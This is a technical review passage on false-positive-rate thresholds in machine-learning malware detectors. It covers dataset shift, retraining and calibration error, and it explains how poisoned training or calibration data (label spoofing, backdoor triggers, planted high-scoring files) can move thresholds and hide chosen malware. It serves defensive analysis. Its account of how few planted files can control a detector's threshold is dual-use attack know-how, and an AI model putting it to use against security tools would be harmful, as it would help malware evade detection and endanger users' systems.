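Researchers only partly follow the advice to set thresholds on separate files. *RS-Del* (2023), which studies detectors that can withstand small edits to a file, sets thresholds on the test set in one group of experiments and on the validation set in another. The 94.48% detection rate that Joyce and colleagues report for EMBER2024 is a point on the test ROC curve.

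Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026), in *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, set a threshold for a 1% FPR on validation files and measured 1.45% on the test files, with 93.47% of the malware detected. The benign test files came from different software from the validation files, which may explain part of the gap. Chance may also explain much of it. They used 14,534 benign files, and if a third of these were for validation and a third for testing, sampling error could raise or lower the measured rate by about 40%. They also report a detection rate of 59.15% at a 0.1% FPR, but they took this figure from the test curve, so a vendor could not count on achieving it.

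*Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) repeats the experiment with a shrunken validation set on intrusion detectors that track how programs, files and network connections on a computer affect one another. These detectors often use the highest score from a benign validation period as the threshold. By the Beta law, the expected FPR is then 1/(*N* + 1) for *N* validation scores, so the amount of validation data determines it, whether or not anyone intended that rate. For one detector, using only a sample of the validation day raised the median number of false positives from 2 to 464, although the model and its test scores did not change.

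### New software and other sources of files

Changes in benign software can move the FPR at a fixed threshold, but changes in malware cannot. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tracked changes in benign software in BODMAS, a dataset of Windows files from August 2019 to September 2020. A threshold meant to give an FPR of 0.1% gave 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another, while the AUC stayed above 0.998. With monthly retraining, the FPR was between 0.03% and 0.19% in every month except January, when it reached 0.34%.

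Some of this variation is probably noise. BODMAS has 77,142 benign files, or about 5,900 a month. At a true FPR of 0.1%, that would produce about six false alarms a month on average, and between two and eleven in 95% of months. Those counts correspond to rates of 0.03% to 0.19%, the same range that Canale found with retraining. The three higher rates would mean 20 or more false alarms in a month, far too many to be explained by chance. Retraining seems to have kept the rate near its target most of the time, with one real failure.

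Software built with tools absent from the training data caused a much larger shift. Canale trained a detector without benign programs built with Microsoft's compiler, then scored those programs. The detector flagged 29.9% of them, compared with 0.09% of benign programs built with tools that were represented in training.

Recomputing the threshold would not have fixed every model. MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, gave 18% of the unfamiliar benign programs a score above 0.999. With the threshold raised enough to bring the FPR on these programs down to 1%, MalConv detected none of the malware. A LightGBM model that used structural features of the same files still caught 99.2% of it. MalConv had apparently learned to recognise the tools that built the benign training files rather than what makes a program malicious.

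Such shortcuts are easy to learn because benign and malicious files often come from different collections. In a pilot test, Basciano and colleagues separated their two classes fairly well using only the compilation year recorded in each program (AUC 0.83) or the name of the tools that built it (0.78 to 0.80). They removed both features from their models' inputs. A model that relies on such clues can do very well on test files from the same collections but fail on a customer's machine.

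Not every change in the files affects a detector's results on benign files. *VX-One* (2026) tests a detector on twelve weeks of later files using conformal prediction, a method that gives each file a set of possible labels intended to include the right one at a chosen rate. The set included the right label for at least 90.5% of benign files in every week, but for only 88.4% of malicious files in the worst week. The files changed modestly but measurably over that time. The result for benign files is reassuring only at a coarse level, because a check that allows the set to miss the right label for almost one benign file in ten could easily fail to detect a rise in FPR from 0.1% to 0.3%.

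### Detection on outside datasets

In *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of decision-tree model on EMBER2018 and BODMAS and tested them on four other datasets of Windows programs. The table shows the results for their LightGBM model, starting with held-out files from the two training datasets.

| Test files | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
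|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER2018 and BODMAS | 99.84% | 97.50% | 91.25% |
| TRITIUM, threats found in 2022 | 99.79% | 96.28% | 81.10% |
| INFERNO, malware made with security-testing tools | 97.72% | 86.47% | 81.91% |
| SOREL-20M | 94.92% | 35.46% | 14.78% |
| ERMDS, including disguised programs | 55.03% | 9.36% | 2.97% |

This pattern probably has more to do with how each collection gathered and labelled its files than with the files' age. TRITIUM's files are at least a year newer than the newest training files, yet the model caught 96% of its malware at 1% FPR. The SOREL-20M files date from 2017 to 2019, which largely overlaps with the training period, but the model caught only 35% of the malware.

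Adding ERMDS to the training data lowered the LightGBM model's detection rate on SOREL-20M from 35.46% to 6.04% at 1% FPR, and from 14.78% to 0.19% at 0.1% FPR. Vieira and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between ERMDS and the other datasets. More varied training data can therefore reduce detection on other datasets, even when none of it is poisoned.

The INFERNO figures at 0.1% FPR deserve little weight because the dataset has only 1,432 benign files, so a rate of 0.1% allows one false alarm. Adding ERMDS to the training data lowered the LightGBM model's detection rate on INFERNO from 81.91% to 45.15% at 0.1% FPR, but only from 86.47% to 86.18% at 1%. One or two benign files with unusually high scores could account for the larger drop.

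The table also understates the problem for an operator, because it gives the detection rate when the FPR is 1% or 0.1% on each outside dataset. A threshold set on EMBER2018 and BODMAS would probably have a different FPR on each of them, and Vieira and colleagues do not report those rates. An operator who uses a detector on a new population of files may lose detection and exceed the target FPR at the same time.

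### Malware that changes while false alarms do not

When only the malware changes, the alarm count does not show that the detector is catching a smaller share of it. In one of the EMBER2024 experiments, Joyce and colleagues tested a classifier on ordinary malware, and then on the 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product had initially missed. They used the same benign files both times, so any given threshold had the same FPR in both tests, but the AUC fell from 0.9969 to 0.9542.

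Lowering the threshold would recover some detections but cause more false alarms, so retraining the model on newer malware is the better remedy. However, Kan and colleagues found that classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even when developers retrain them.

### Retraining changes what a threshold means

A threshold carried over from an old model can miss the target false-positive rate on a retrained model, even if both models rank files identically. Suppose a model estimates the probability *p* that a file is malicious. By Bayes' rule, the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) equal the file's likelihood ratio multiplied by the number of malicious training files per benign one. If the vendor retrains with twice as much malware per benign file and nothing else changes, the odds double for every file, which preserves the ranking but can push more benign files over the old threshold.

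A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9. After retraining, a file reaches those odds if its old odds were at least 4.5, or a score of 0.82. If the threshold stays at 0.9, every benign file that used to score between 0.82 and 0.9 becomes a false positive. The detector also catches more malware, because it now operates at a different point on the same ROC curve. Recomputing the threshold would raise it to odds of 18, or a score of 0.947, and the detector would flag the same files as before.

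The effect on the FPR depends on how many benign files lie near the threshold. As a rough guide, interpolating between Berlin's raw card-fraud scores for 1% and 0.1% FPR suggests that doubling the odds would raise an FPR of 0.1% to about 0.25%. A vendor could cause a shift of this size just by adding a large new batch of malware to the training data.

A change in the information a model receives can have the same effect. Basciano and colleagues found that one such change raised the FPR from 1.17% to 2.58% at the same threshold.

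Retraining also changes how files rank against each other, and recomputing the threshold does not undo this. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) uses the term "negative flip" for a file that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all files in a dataset that are negative flips. When the file is malicious, malware that the product used to stop can now get through, so attackers can reuse old malware.

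Negative flips among benign files can be numerous even if the FPR stays on target. Suppose the old and new models each flag 0.1% of benign files, but only half of the files they flag are the same. The new model then flags 0.05% of benign files that the old one passed. A vendor that scans ten million benign files a day would see 5,000 new false alarms daily, even though the total stays at 10,000.

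### Telling the causes apart

The ordinary causes of a wrong FPR leave different traces and need different repairs.

| What moved | What the operator sees | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the developers chose the threshold on test files or on too few benign files | An FPR that is too high or too low from the first day | A threshold set on separate benign files, and more of them |
| Benign scores, because of new software or a new source of files | More or fewer false alarms, often from a few products | A threshold recomputed on recent benign files, and retraining if this costs too much detection |
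| Malicious scores, because malware changed | The usual number of false alarms, with missed malware discovered later | Retraining on newer malware |
| The score scale, because of retraining or a change in the model's input | A sudden change in false alarms and detections on the day of the update | A threshold recomputed on the new scores |

Several of these changes can happen at once, since vendors often retrain because files have changed. An operator who has kept the old model and its calibration files can separate the effects. The operator can keep the old threshold and score the old benign files with the new model to measure how much retraining moved the FPR, then score recent benign files with the old model to measure how much changes in software moved it.

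If the FPR on the old files rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, for example, the new model caused the increase. The underlying cause could be a harmless change in the mix of training files or a poisoned batch among them, and the developers can't tell which from the increase alone. The comparison is also valid only if they kept the old calibration files out of the new training data. Otherwise, the measured FPR will be lower than the true rate.

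## How poisoned training data moves scores and thresholds

Poisoned training files move a threshold only by changing scores. If the old threshold is kept after the scores change, both the FPR and the TPR can change. A recomputed threshold follows the highest benign scores and keeps the FPR within its limit, but the TPR can stay the same or fall sharply, depending on which scores the poisoning changed.

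### From a training label to a threshold

Each decision tree in a model such as LightGBM sorts the training files into groups with similar features. The labels in a group determine how much the tree adds to the score of any file that lands there. Suppose a group contains 50 benign files and no malware. If an attacker gets 50 similar files labelled "malicious" into the training set, half of the group's labels are now malicious, and every new file that lands there scores higher. Adding the same 50 files to a group of 50,000 would barely change the scores.

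*Exploring Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the same effect for learned detectors in general. Poisoned files have the most influence where they are numerous, where few other training files have similar features, or where the model is already unsure. An attacker can therefore change some scores a great deal by poisoning a very small share of the training data.

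The threshold responds only if the change reaches the top of the benign scores. Let S₀(*t*) be the share of benign files that score at least *t* under the clean model, and S₁(*t*) the same share under the poisoned model. The clean threshold *t*₀ satisfies S₀(*t*₀) = α. If the operator carries it over, the FPR becomes S₁(*t*₀). If the operator recomputes it, the new threshold *t*₁ satisfies S₁(*t*₁) = α. For small changes,

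*t*₁ − *t*₀ ≈ (S₁(*t*₀) − α) / *f*₁(*t*₀),

where *f*₁(*t*₀) is the density of benign scores at the old threshold under the poisoned model. The numerator is the amount by which the carried-over threshold overshoots the budget. The denominator is small because few benign files score that high, so a slight overshoot can mean a large move in the threshold.

### When all scores fall together

Suppose the scores of benign files follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and the scores of malware follow N(4,1). At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold without poisoning is 3.09, and 82% of malware scores above it. The table shows the effect of two kinds of poisoning. One lowers every score by 1, and the other moves 0.5% of benign files to N(6,1). In both cases the calibration files are benign and correctly labelled, because planted calibration files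 move the threshold in a different way.

| Model and threshold | Threshold | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 3.09 | 0.1% | 82% |
| All scores 1 lower, threshold carried over | 3.09 | 0.002% | 46% |
| All scores 1 lower, threshold recomputed | 2.09 | 0.1% | 82% |
| 0.5% of benign files at N(6,1), threshold carried over | 3.09 | 0.6% | 82% |
| 0.5% of benign files at N(6,1), threshold recomputed | 6.84 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

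When every score falls by 1, the carried-over threshold is too high, and the detector misses more than half of the malware. A vendor that scans ten million benign files a day would see daily false alarms drop from 10,000 to about 200, which could easily look like an improvement. The files still rank in the same order, so recomputing the threshold restores the original detection rate.

An attacker would find it hard to lower every score equally just by adding benign training files. If the scores are natural logarithms of the odds that a file is malicious, lowering every score by 1 divides the odds by about 2.7. By Bayes' rule, that would take about 2.7 times as many benign training files for each malicious one.

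### When a few benign files rise

Moving 0.5% of benign files to high scores has the opposite result. The files could be one widespread kind of software, such as programs built with the same tool. With a carried-over threshold, the detector still catches 82% of the malware, but false alarms for the same vendor rise from 10,000 to 60,000 a day. Recomputing the threshold raises it to 6.84, which brings false alarms back to 10,000 a day, but the detector then catches about one malicious file in 450.

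With 10,000 calibration files, about 50 would belong to the affected group, and the ten files that set the threshold would almost certainly all be among them. The operator has followed the procedure correctly, the FPR is on target, and the AUC has fallen only from 0.998 to 0.993.

The same thing happened without an attacker in Canale's test of MalConv. Once the threshold was high enough to let through most programs from an unfamiliar compiler, MalConv caught no malware.

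When the operator recomputes the threshold, the loss in detection depends on whether the share of benign files that moved exceeds the budget. In the next table, the budget stays at 0.1% and that share varies.

| Benign files moved to N(6,1) | FPR at carried-over threshold | Recomputed threshold | TPR at recomputed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 3.09 | 82% |
| 0.05% | 0.15% | 3.29 | 76% |
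| 0.1% | 0.20% | 4.05 | 48% |
| 0.2% | 0.30% | 6.00 | 2.3% |
| 0.5% | 0.60% | 6.84 | 0.2% |

If the share is below 0.1%, the threshold rises only a little, because all of the moved files and some ordinary benign files fit within the budget. Above 0.1%, the moved files exceed the budget, so the threshold has to rise until some of them score below it. The approximation above works only for small shares. At a share of 0.05%, it predicts a rise of 0.15 and the actual rise is 0.20, but at 0.5%, it predicts only 1.5 and the actual rise is 3.75.

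The same poisoning lowers the TPR much less when the budget is looser. At a budget of 1%, moving 0.5% of benign files lowers the TPR at the recomputed threshold from 95% to 92%. The strict budgets that operators need are therefore the most vulnerable to this kind of poisoning.

### Benign apps labelled as malware

Real poisoning rarely moves scores so neatly. *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) measures how much malware Android detectors catch when the threshold is reset after poisoning. It studies label spoofing, in which an attacker takes a benign app and adds a harmless fragment that antivirus products recognise from known malware. The app still works and the features that common detectors use stay the same, but its label changes to "malicious". The attack, called AndroVenom, needs no access to the detector or its training process. A journal version of the paper appeared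 in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2026.

To test the first step, they submitted 160 altered apps to VirusTotal. On average, 13 of 62 antivirus products flagged each app. No product flagged any of the 20,284 apps they had repackaged without the fragment, so the fragment caused the detections, not the repackaging. They then had the 160 apps deleted from VirusTotal and simulated the remaining steps by changing labels in their own training data.

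The dataset contained about 41,000 apps, half of them benign. For each of ten random splits, Lan and colleagues trained on 80% of the apps and tested on the rest. They used three sets of features. Drebin records permissions, network addresses and API calls (calls to functions that Android provides). MaMaDroid records which kinds of API call follow one another, and MalScan records which functions are most central to the program. They calculated the thresholds that gave FPRs of 0.1% and 1% separately for every model, clean or poisoned, so the table shows detection rates at each model's own thresholds, averaged over the ten splits.

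| Features and model | 0.1% FPR, clean | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 20% poisoned | 1% FPR, clean | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear support vector machine | 60.1% | 56.9% | 48.1% | 23.4% | 92.4% | 57.3% |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 85.2% | 83.9% | 78.1% | 71.8% | 96.5% | 91.3% |
| Drebin, neural network | 54.9% | 43.3% | 14.7% | 7.9% | 90.3% | 46.7% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0% | 56.4% | 53.0% | 40.8% | 85.8% | 80.5% |
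| MalScan, random forest | 67.8% | 66.0% | 67.0% | 56.2% | 88.4% | 81.6% |

The paper describes the poisoned share as a percentage of the benign training apps, but its counts match percentages of the whole training set. At 1%, for instance, 328 of about 32,900 apps had the wrong label. Since half of the training apps were benign, at a 20% share about 40% of the benign apps were labeled "malicious".

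All five models lost detection at 20% poisoning even though the threshold was new, so the poisoning did more than shift the scale. This is not what one would expect from an ideal model. Lan and colleagues chose the mislabelled apps at random. If a model estimates the probability *p* that a file is malicious, and a random share *q* of benign training files gets the wrong label, the estimate becomes

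*p*′ = *p* + *q*(1 − *p*).

A file with a higher *p* always has a higher *p*′, so the ranking stays the same and a recomputed threshold would recover every lost detection. But real models learn from a limited number of files and can fit individual wrong labels. Benign apps that resemble a mislabelled one then score higher than they should. This probably explains why the neural network, which went through the training data 5,000 times, lost the most. Lan and colleagues attribute the resilience of boosted trees to the way each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones.

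The figures at 0.1% FPR are noisy. Each test set had about 4,150 benign apps, so only about four of them set the threshold. Lan and colleagues mention no separate calibration set. If an operator used a threshold based on 4,150 benign apps, the 95% range for its realised FPR would be 0.026% to 0.21% under the Beta law. The clean models' detection rates also had standard deviations of 3 to 14 percentage points across the ten splits. Four of the models lose one to four points at 1% poisoning, which could be chance, but the losses at 20% are too large for that. At 1% FPR, about 40 benign apps set the threshold, and the clean models' detection rates varied by only one or two points.

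Lan and colleagues also ran a small version of the experiment with 1,000 apps, in which eight mislabelled apps lowered the neural network's TPR from 66.8% to 46.4% at a nominal 0.1% FPR. This result provides little evidence about performance at a real 0.1% FPR, because the test sets had only about 100 benign apps, so the setting allowed no false alarms, and the standard deviations were above 25 points.

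An operator might prefer to keep the detection rate and accept more false alarms. In the large experiment, with the TPR held at 95%, poisoning 20% of the training data led to five to seven times as many false alarms. The FPR rose from 0.6% to 3.0% for the boosted trees, from 1.7% to 12.0% for the support vector machine, and from 2.1% to 13.9% for the neural network.

### Attacks on chosen files

An attacker who wants a detector to block one particular program needs far fewer training files. Lan and colleagues targeted the TikTok app by adding slightly different copies of its features to the training data, all labelled "malicious". With five copies, or 0.015% of the training set, the support vector machine and the boosted trees both flagged the real app every time at the 1% FPR threshold.

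At the 0.1% threshold, neither the boosted trees nor the support vector machine flagged TikTok with five copies. The poisoning had evidently raised its score past the looser threshold but not the stricter one. With 100 copies, the boosted trees flagged it 80% of the time, but the support vector machine never did, even with 1,000. The stricter threshold did not stop the two random forests from flagging it 90% and 80% of the time with only five copies.

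A single app has almost no effect on the threshold. One extra false positive among 4,150 benign apps adds 0.024 percentage points to the FPR, and detection of other malware changed little. The effect could be much larger for an operator who counts scans rather than distinct files. If a popular program accounts for 0.5% of all benign scans, raising its score would resemble the second case in the normal-distribution example.

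In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed chosen Windows programs just enough to reverse the verdicts of antivirus products, while leaving intact most of what a learned detector measures. Altered malware was labeled benign, and altered benign programs were labeled malicious. Unlike label spoofing, their attack does not depend on hiding the changes in a part of the file that the detector ignores.

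The study used 241,070 Windows files, split about evenly between benign and malicious, and trained eight kinds of detector from scratch on clean and poisoned data. The labels for the poisoned files came from 13 antivirus products, and a file counted as benign only if none of the 13 flagged it. The targets were 30 malicious and 30 benign files that the detectors trained on clean data had classified correctly.

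When the training data included 100 altered copies of each target, the poisoned detectors misclassified an average of 92.1% of the unaltered targets, missing 96.7% of the malicious ones and flagging 87.5% of the benign ones. The copies of each target made up 0.06% of the training data, and the copies of all 60 targets made up 3.7%. With five copies per target, or 0.22% of the training data in total, the detectors still misclassified an average of 56% of the targets.

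The evidence that altering a file can get it mislabelled is stronger for benign programs than for malware. When Yang and colleagues submitted altered benign files to VirusTotal, the average number of products that flagged them rose from 0 to 25.9, well above the usual cutoff for a "malicious" label. For altered malware, the average fell from 52.4 to 29.4, which is still far too many for a "benign" label. The high success rate against malicious targets therefore applies only to dataset builders who rely on a smaller group of products than the full VirusTotal set.

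### Malware labelled as benign

Some malware can enter the training data labeled "benign" because an existing detector misses it. Košťál and Jureček simulated this in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), using Windows malware that automated tools had altered to evade detection. They trained LightGBM classifiers on a public malware collection, with the altered malware added as 0.1% to 20% of the training data, and varied how much of the altered malware was mislabeled.

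On the dataset that groups malware by family, the classifier trained on clean data missed 26.1% of altered malware in a held-out test set. When 0.5% of the training data was altered malware labelled "benign", the classifier missed 92.8%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and TPR into one number between 0 and 1, stayed at 0.996 on ordinary test files.

Training on altered malware with correct labels improved detection, so the wrong labels caused the harm. When no more than a tenth of the altered malware was mislabelled, the classifiers generally missed less malware than the one trained on clean data, but when a fifth or more was mislabelled, they missed more at every poisoning share tested. On a second dataset, which groups malware by type, the clean classifier already missed 72.9% of altered malware, so poisoning had less room to raise the miss rate.

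The jump from 26.1% to 92.8% comes from an unusually uniform dataset. A clean classifier trained on it caught only 27.5% of the malware in the second dataset, and Košťál and Jureček suspect it had overfitted to a few families. The same tools produced the altered files for both training and testing, so the figure applies to malware that closely resembles the poison.

Košťál and Jureček do not state the threshold of the retrained classifiers, so it is unclear how much of the loss a recomputed threshold would recover. If poisoning had lowered all scores, the classifier should also have missed more ordinary malware. The F1 score stayed steady, which suggests that poisoning lowered mainly the scores of the altered malware, in which case recomputing the threshold would help little. However, ordinary malware in such a uniform dataset may score so high that a general drop would not affect the F1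 score.

The same paper also reuses a threshold from an earlier model, in a step unrelated to poisoning. To decide which altered files evaded detection, Košťál and Jureček used a publicly available EMBER model trained on 2018 data and a threshold of 0.871. They took that value from results for a model trained on 2017 data, where it gave an FPR below 0.1%. They did not remeasure the FPR on the newer model and acknowledge that it may differ. At this threshold, the newer model caught only 42.1% of the unaltered malware in the family dataset. Without the newer model's FPR, nobody can tell whether a lower threshold would have caught more malware within the false-positive limit.

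### Malware with a hidden trigger

A backdoor attack can leave the threshold unchanged. If it lowers only the scores of malware that contains the trigger, the benign scores do not change, so the recomputed threshold equals the carried-over one. If this malware scores like ordinary benign files in the normal-distribution example, the detector catches 0.1% of it, while the FPR and the detection rate for other malware stay the same.

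Severi and colleagues demonstrated a backdoor of this kind in 2020 and published the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2021. They used the first version of the EMBER dataset, with 600,000 training files. The trigger was a combination of values in eight of the 2,351 features. They added it to benign files, which kept their correct labels, so the attacker did not need to influence the labelling. With 6,000 of these files, or 1% of the training set, a LightGBM model detected less than 3% of malware that contained the trigger. A clean model had detected all of this malware before they added the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary test files changed by less than 0.1% on average. With 0.25% poisoning, the model still missed more than half of the malware with the trigger.

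These results measure accuracy rather than detection at a chosen FPR. The clean LightGBM model had an FPR of 1.12%, more than ten times a limit of 0.1%. Raising the threshold to meet that limit could only reduce detection of malware with the trigger, so the attack would still work. The clean model would also detect less malware at that threshold, so the difference between the clean and poisoned models would look somewhat smaller.

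In this experiment, Severi and colleagues could set the eight features freely, which is not always possible in a working program. In *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (2020), Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues limited the trigger to additions that do not change what a program does. They used a later version of EMBER and tried to hide one malicious file at a time, repeating the attack for 23,400 files from 234 families.

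This took much more poison. On average, Shapira and colleagues had to poison 4.1% of the training data to halve a LightGBM model's detection of the chosen file, and 8.7% to reduce it to zero. For a neural network, the shares were 3.7% and 7.5%. If a vendor trains on tens of millions of files, an attacker would have to get millions of poisoned ones into the training data, though Shapira and colleagues suggest that the attacker could spread the trigger through a software library that many legitimate programs include.

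### Missing thresholds

None of the published results for these experiments include both the clean and poisoned thresholds at the same FPR. Lan and colleagues recomputed the thresholds but published only the resulting rates. A lower TPR at a fixed FPR could mean that benign scores rose, malware scores fell, or both, and the threshold values would help distinguish these cases.

The other four studies measure an attack's success by counting wrong verdicts, not by the detection rate at a stated FPR budget. A classifier that picks the more likely class has an implicit threshold of 0.5 and keeps it after every retraining, so its results are closer to those from a carried-over threshold than to those from a recomputed one.

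The FPR can rise substantially even when accuracy or F1 barely changes. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues with labels from 13 antivirus products, the average F1 score fell from 97.43% to 97.37% when they attacked all 60 targets. With about 24,000 benign and 24,000 malicious test files, that is roughly 30 more errors. If all of them were false positives, the FPR would rise by about 0.12 percentage points, enough to more than double a rate of 0.1%. In the strongest LightGBM attack by Shapira and colleagues, accuracy fell from 97.87% to 97.12%, or about 1,500 more errors among 200,000 test files. If only a tenth of these were false positives, the FPR would rise by 0.15 percentage points.

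A direct test would measure FPR and TPR in three cases: a clean model at its own threshold, a poisoned model at the clean model's threshold, and the poisoned model at a recomputed threshold. It would also need a second clean model, retrained with different random choices, to show how far the threshold moves without poisoning. EMBER's test set has 100,000 benign files, enough to set a threshold whose FPR is within about a fifth of a 0.1% target, but researchers would need other benign files to measure the realised FPR.

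## What happens when the files that set the threshold are contaminated

A calibration set can contain the wrong files even when nobody has tampered with the training data. The model then scores every file as it should and its ROC curve stays the same, but the operator picks the wrong point on the curve. At strict false-positive budgets, very few wrong files are enough to cause this, because only the highest-scoring files in the set determine the threshold.

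### How far a few wrong files move the rate

Suppose that a share ε of the calibration set consists of files that do not belong there, such as malware labelled "benign". The operator does not know this and chooses the threshold that a share α of the whole set reaches. If a share *G* of the wrong files reach it, then

(1 − ε) × FPR + ε × *G* = α,

where the FPR counts only truly benign files. Rearranging gives

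FPR = (α − ε*G*) / (1 − ε).

If all the wrong files score above the threshold, *G* is 1 and the FPR falls to (α − ε)/(1 − ε). If none of them reaches the threshold, *G* is 0 and the FPR rises to α/(1 − ε). If the wrong files score like benign ones, *G* is α and the FPR stays at α.

The first of these rates reaches zero when ε equals α. From that point on, the wrong files fill all of the top *k* places, and one of them sets the threshold. An attacker who controls 0.1% of the calibration set can therefore set the threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate.

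The next table shows this calculation for 100,000 calibration files and *k* = 100. The detection rates come from the normal-distribution example in the previous section, where benign scores follow N(0,1) and malware scores follow N(4,1).

| Change to the calibration set | File that sets the threshold | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100th-highest benign file | 0.100% | 82% |
| 50 files replaced with high scorers | 50th-highest benign file | 0.050% | 76% |
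| 90 files replaced with high scorers | 10th-highest benign file | 0.010% | 61% |
| 99 files replaced with high scorers | Highest benign file | 0.001% | 40% |
| 100 files replaced with high scorers | Lowest planted file | 0.001% or less | 40% or less |
| 100 files replaced with low scorers | 100th-highest benign file | 0.1001% | 82% |
| 50,000 files replaced with low scorers | 100th-highest benign file | 0.200% | 87% |
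| 50 of the top 100 benign files removed | 150th-highest benign file | 0.150% | 85% |
| All of the top 100 benign files removed | 200th-highest benign file | 0.200% | 87% |

Replacing 50 files halves the FPR and lowers the detection rate by six points. The last few replacements reduce detection much more, because the threshold moves into the thin upper tail of the benign scores. Once 100 planted files outscore all the benign ones, the attacker controls the threshold. If all 100 have the maximum possible score, the detector flags only files with that score.

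Low-scoring files are almost harmless by comparison. They only dilute the set, so an attacker would have to replace half of it with such files to double the FPR. Removing the 100 highest-scoring benign files would also double the FPR.

A small contamination can be mistaken for chance variation. With *m* high-scoring planted files, the realised FPR follows a Beta(*k* − *m*, *n* + 1 − *k*) distribution instead of Beta(*k*, *n* + 1 − *k*). For 50 planted files among 100,000, 95% of realised rates fall between 0.037% and 0.065%, well below the clean range of 0.081% to 0.121%. In a set of 10,000 files with *k* = 10, five planted files also halve the average rate, to 0.05%, but the clean range for a set of that size is 0.048% to 0.171%, so the operator could easily attribute the result to chance.

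The operator also has little reason to investigate. A vendor that scans ten million benign files a day would see 5,000 false alarms instead of 10,000, and customers rarely complain about getting fewer false alarms.

### How high-scoring benign files go missing

An attacker could use label spoofing to get benign files labelled "malicious", which would remove them from the calibration set. This lowers the threshold only if the removed files were among the highest-scoring, so the attacker would need some idea of which benign files the model scores highly.

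Ordinary labelling rules can have the same effect. Dataset builders often discard files that only one or two antivirus products detect. Some of these are harmless programs that resemble malware, and a learned detector is likely to give them high scores. A threshold set without them will be too low for a customer who has them installed. If the rule removes one benign file in 2,000, and all the removed files score above the threshold, the FPR in use is 0.15% rather than 0.1%.

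### Undetected malware in the benign set

High-scoring malware can also contaminate the benign files without an attacker, because malware that no antivirus product has detected yet can be labelled "benign". Joyce and colleagues found 6,315 malicious files that were initially missed. Without a waiting period before labelling, these would make up 0.2% of a benign collection of 3.2 million files, twice an allowed false-positive rate of 0.1%.

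New malware variants often score high even before any vendor has written a signature for them, because they can share header fields, strings and other features with known malware. These are the files that operators most want a learned detector to catch, but including them in the calibration set raises the detector's threshold.

Not all of these files score high. In the experiment by Joyce and colleagues, an initially missed file outscored a random benign file about 95% of the time, compared with 99.7% for ordinary malware. We can't tell from this how many would reach the top 0.1% of benign scores. If similar files are also labeled "benign" in the training data, the model may learn to score them low, so the detector misses them and they have less effect on the threshold.

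The formula gives a simple limit for the case in which the mislabelled malware scores like other malware. *G* is then the detection rate itself, so

(1 − ε) × FPR + ε × TPR = α,

and the TPR cannot exceed α/ε. At a budget of 0.1%, a calibration set with 1% undetected malware limits detection to 10%, however good the model is. In the normal-distribution example, a contamination of 0.1% lowers the TPR from 82% to 71%, and 0.2% lowers it to 49%. The damage at 0.1% is much smaller than in the table above because about three in ten of the mislabelled files score below the threshold.

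Checking the threshold on a second set of files labelled benign from the same source would not reveal the problem. The second set contains the same share of malware, so the measured rate is about α, as intended. In the example with 0.2% contamination, the detector flags 0.1% of the files labelled benign, but about 97% of those are malware. An analyst would have to inspect the flagged files to discover the contamination.

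### What remains of the Neyman-Pearson guarantee

The umbrella algorithm of Tong and colleagues limits the chance that the FPR exceeds α. If the calibration set is contaminated, the guarantee applies to the mixture of benign and contaminating files. When the contaminating files score high, the true FPR is lower than the guarantee requires, so the operator is still protected against false alarms but misses more malware. If high-scoring benign files are missing from the calibration set, the guarantee can fail.

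The algorithm's safety margin also reduces the number of planted files needed to control the threshold. For a 0.1% budget and a tolerance δ of 5%, the algorithm chooses rank 84 in a set of 100,000 files and rank 5 in a set of 10,000. An attacker can therefore control the threshold with 84 high-scoring files in the larger set or five in the smaller one, compared with 100 and ten under the simple rule. With the minimum of 2,995 files, the threshold is the highest score in the set, so a single contaminating file can determine it. If one file in a thousand is high-scoring malware, a set this size has a 95% chance of containing at least one.

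*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) measures this effect and proposes a correction. It assumes that a fixed share of each labelled class is mislabelled, and that the mislabelled examples are otherwise typical of their true class. In one example, benign scores follow N(0,1), malicious scores follow N(2,1), and 15% of the examples labelled "benign" are malicious. A threshold of 2.52 flags 5% of the examples labelled "benign" but only 0.6% of the truly benign ones. It detects 30% of malicious examples, whereas a threshold that flagged 5% of truly benign examples would detect 64%.

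Their correction estimates the gap between the two false-positive rates. Let *m*₀ be the share of "benign" examples that really are benign, and *m*₁ the share of "malicious" examples that are really benign. At any threshold,

gap = (1 − *m*₀)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁) × (share of "malicious" examples flagged − share of "benign" examples flagged).

The operator can measure the last two shares using only the noisy labels. The algorithm calculates the usual high-confidence upper limit on the FPR at each rank, subtracts the estimated gap, and chooses the lowest threshold for which the result is at most α. Unlike the original procedure, it needs examples of both classes to set the threshold, and it splits the "benign" examples into three parts, one each for training, choosing the threshold and estimating the gap.

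Yao and colleagues proved that the true FPR then exceeds α with probability at most δ, plus terms that shrink as the samples grow. They tested both versions on 4,601 emails, with legitimate mail as the benign class. They trained on a fifth of the emails, with 5% of the emails under each label mislabelled, and set both α and δ to 10%. The table shows the results over 1,000 repetitions.

| Model | Runs over 10% FPR, original | Runs over 10% FPR, corrected | Spam missed, original | Spam missed, corrected |
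|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0% | 8.2% | 27.2% | 20.5% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0% | 9.6% | 31.4% | 22.6% |
| Support vector machine | 0.4% | 9.3% | 21.8% | 18.3% |
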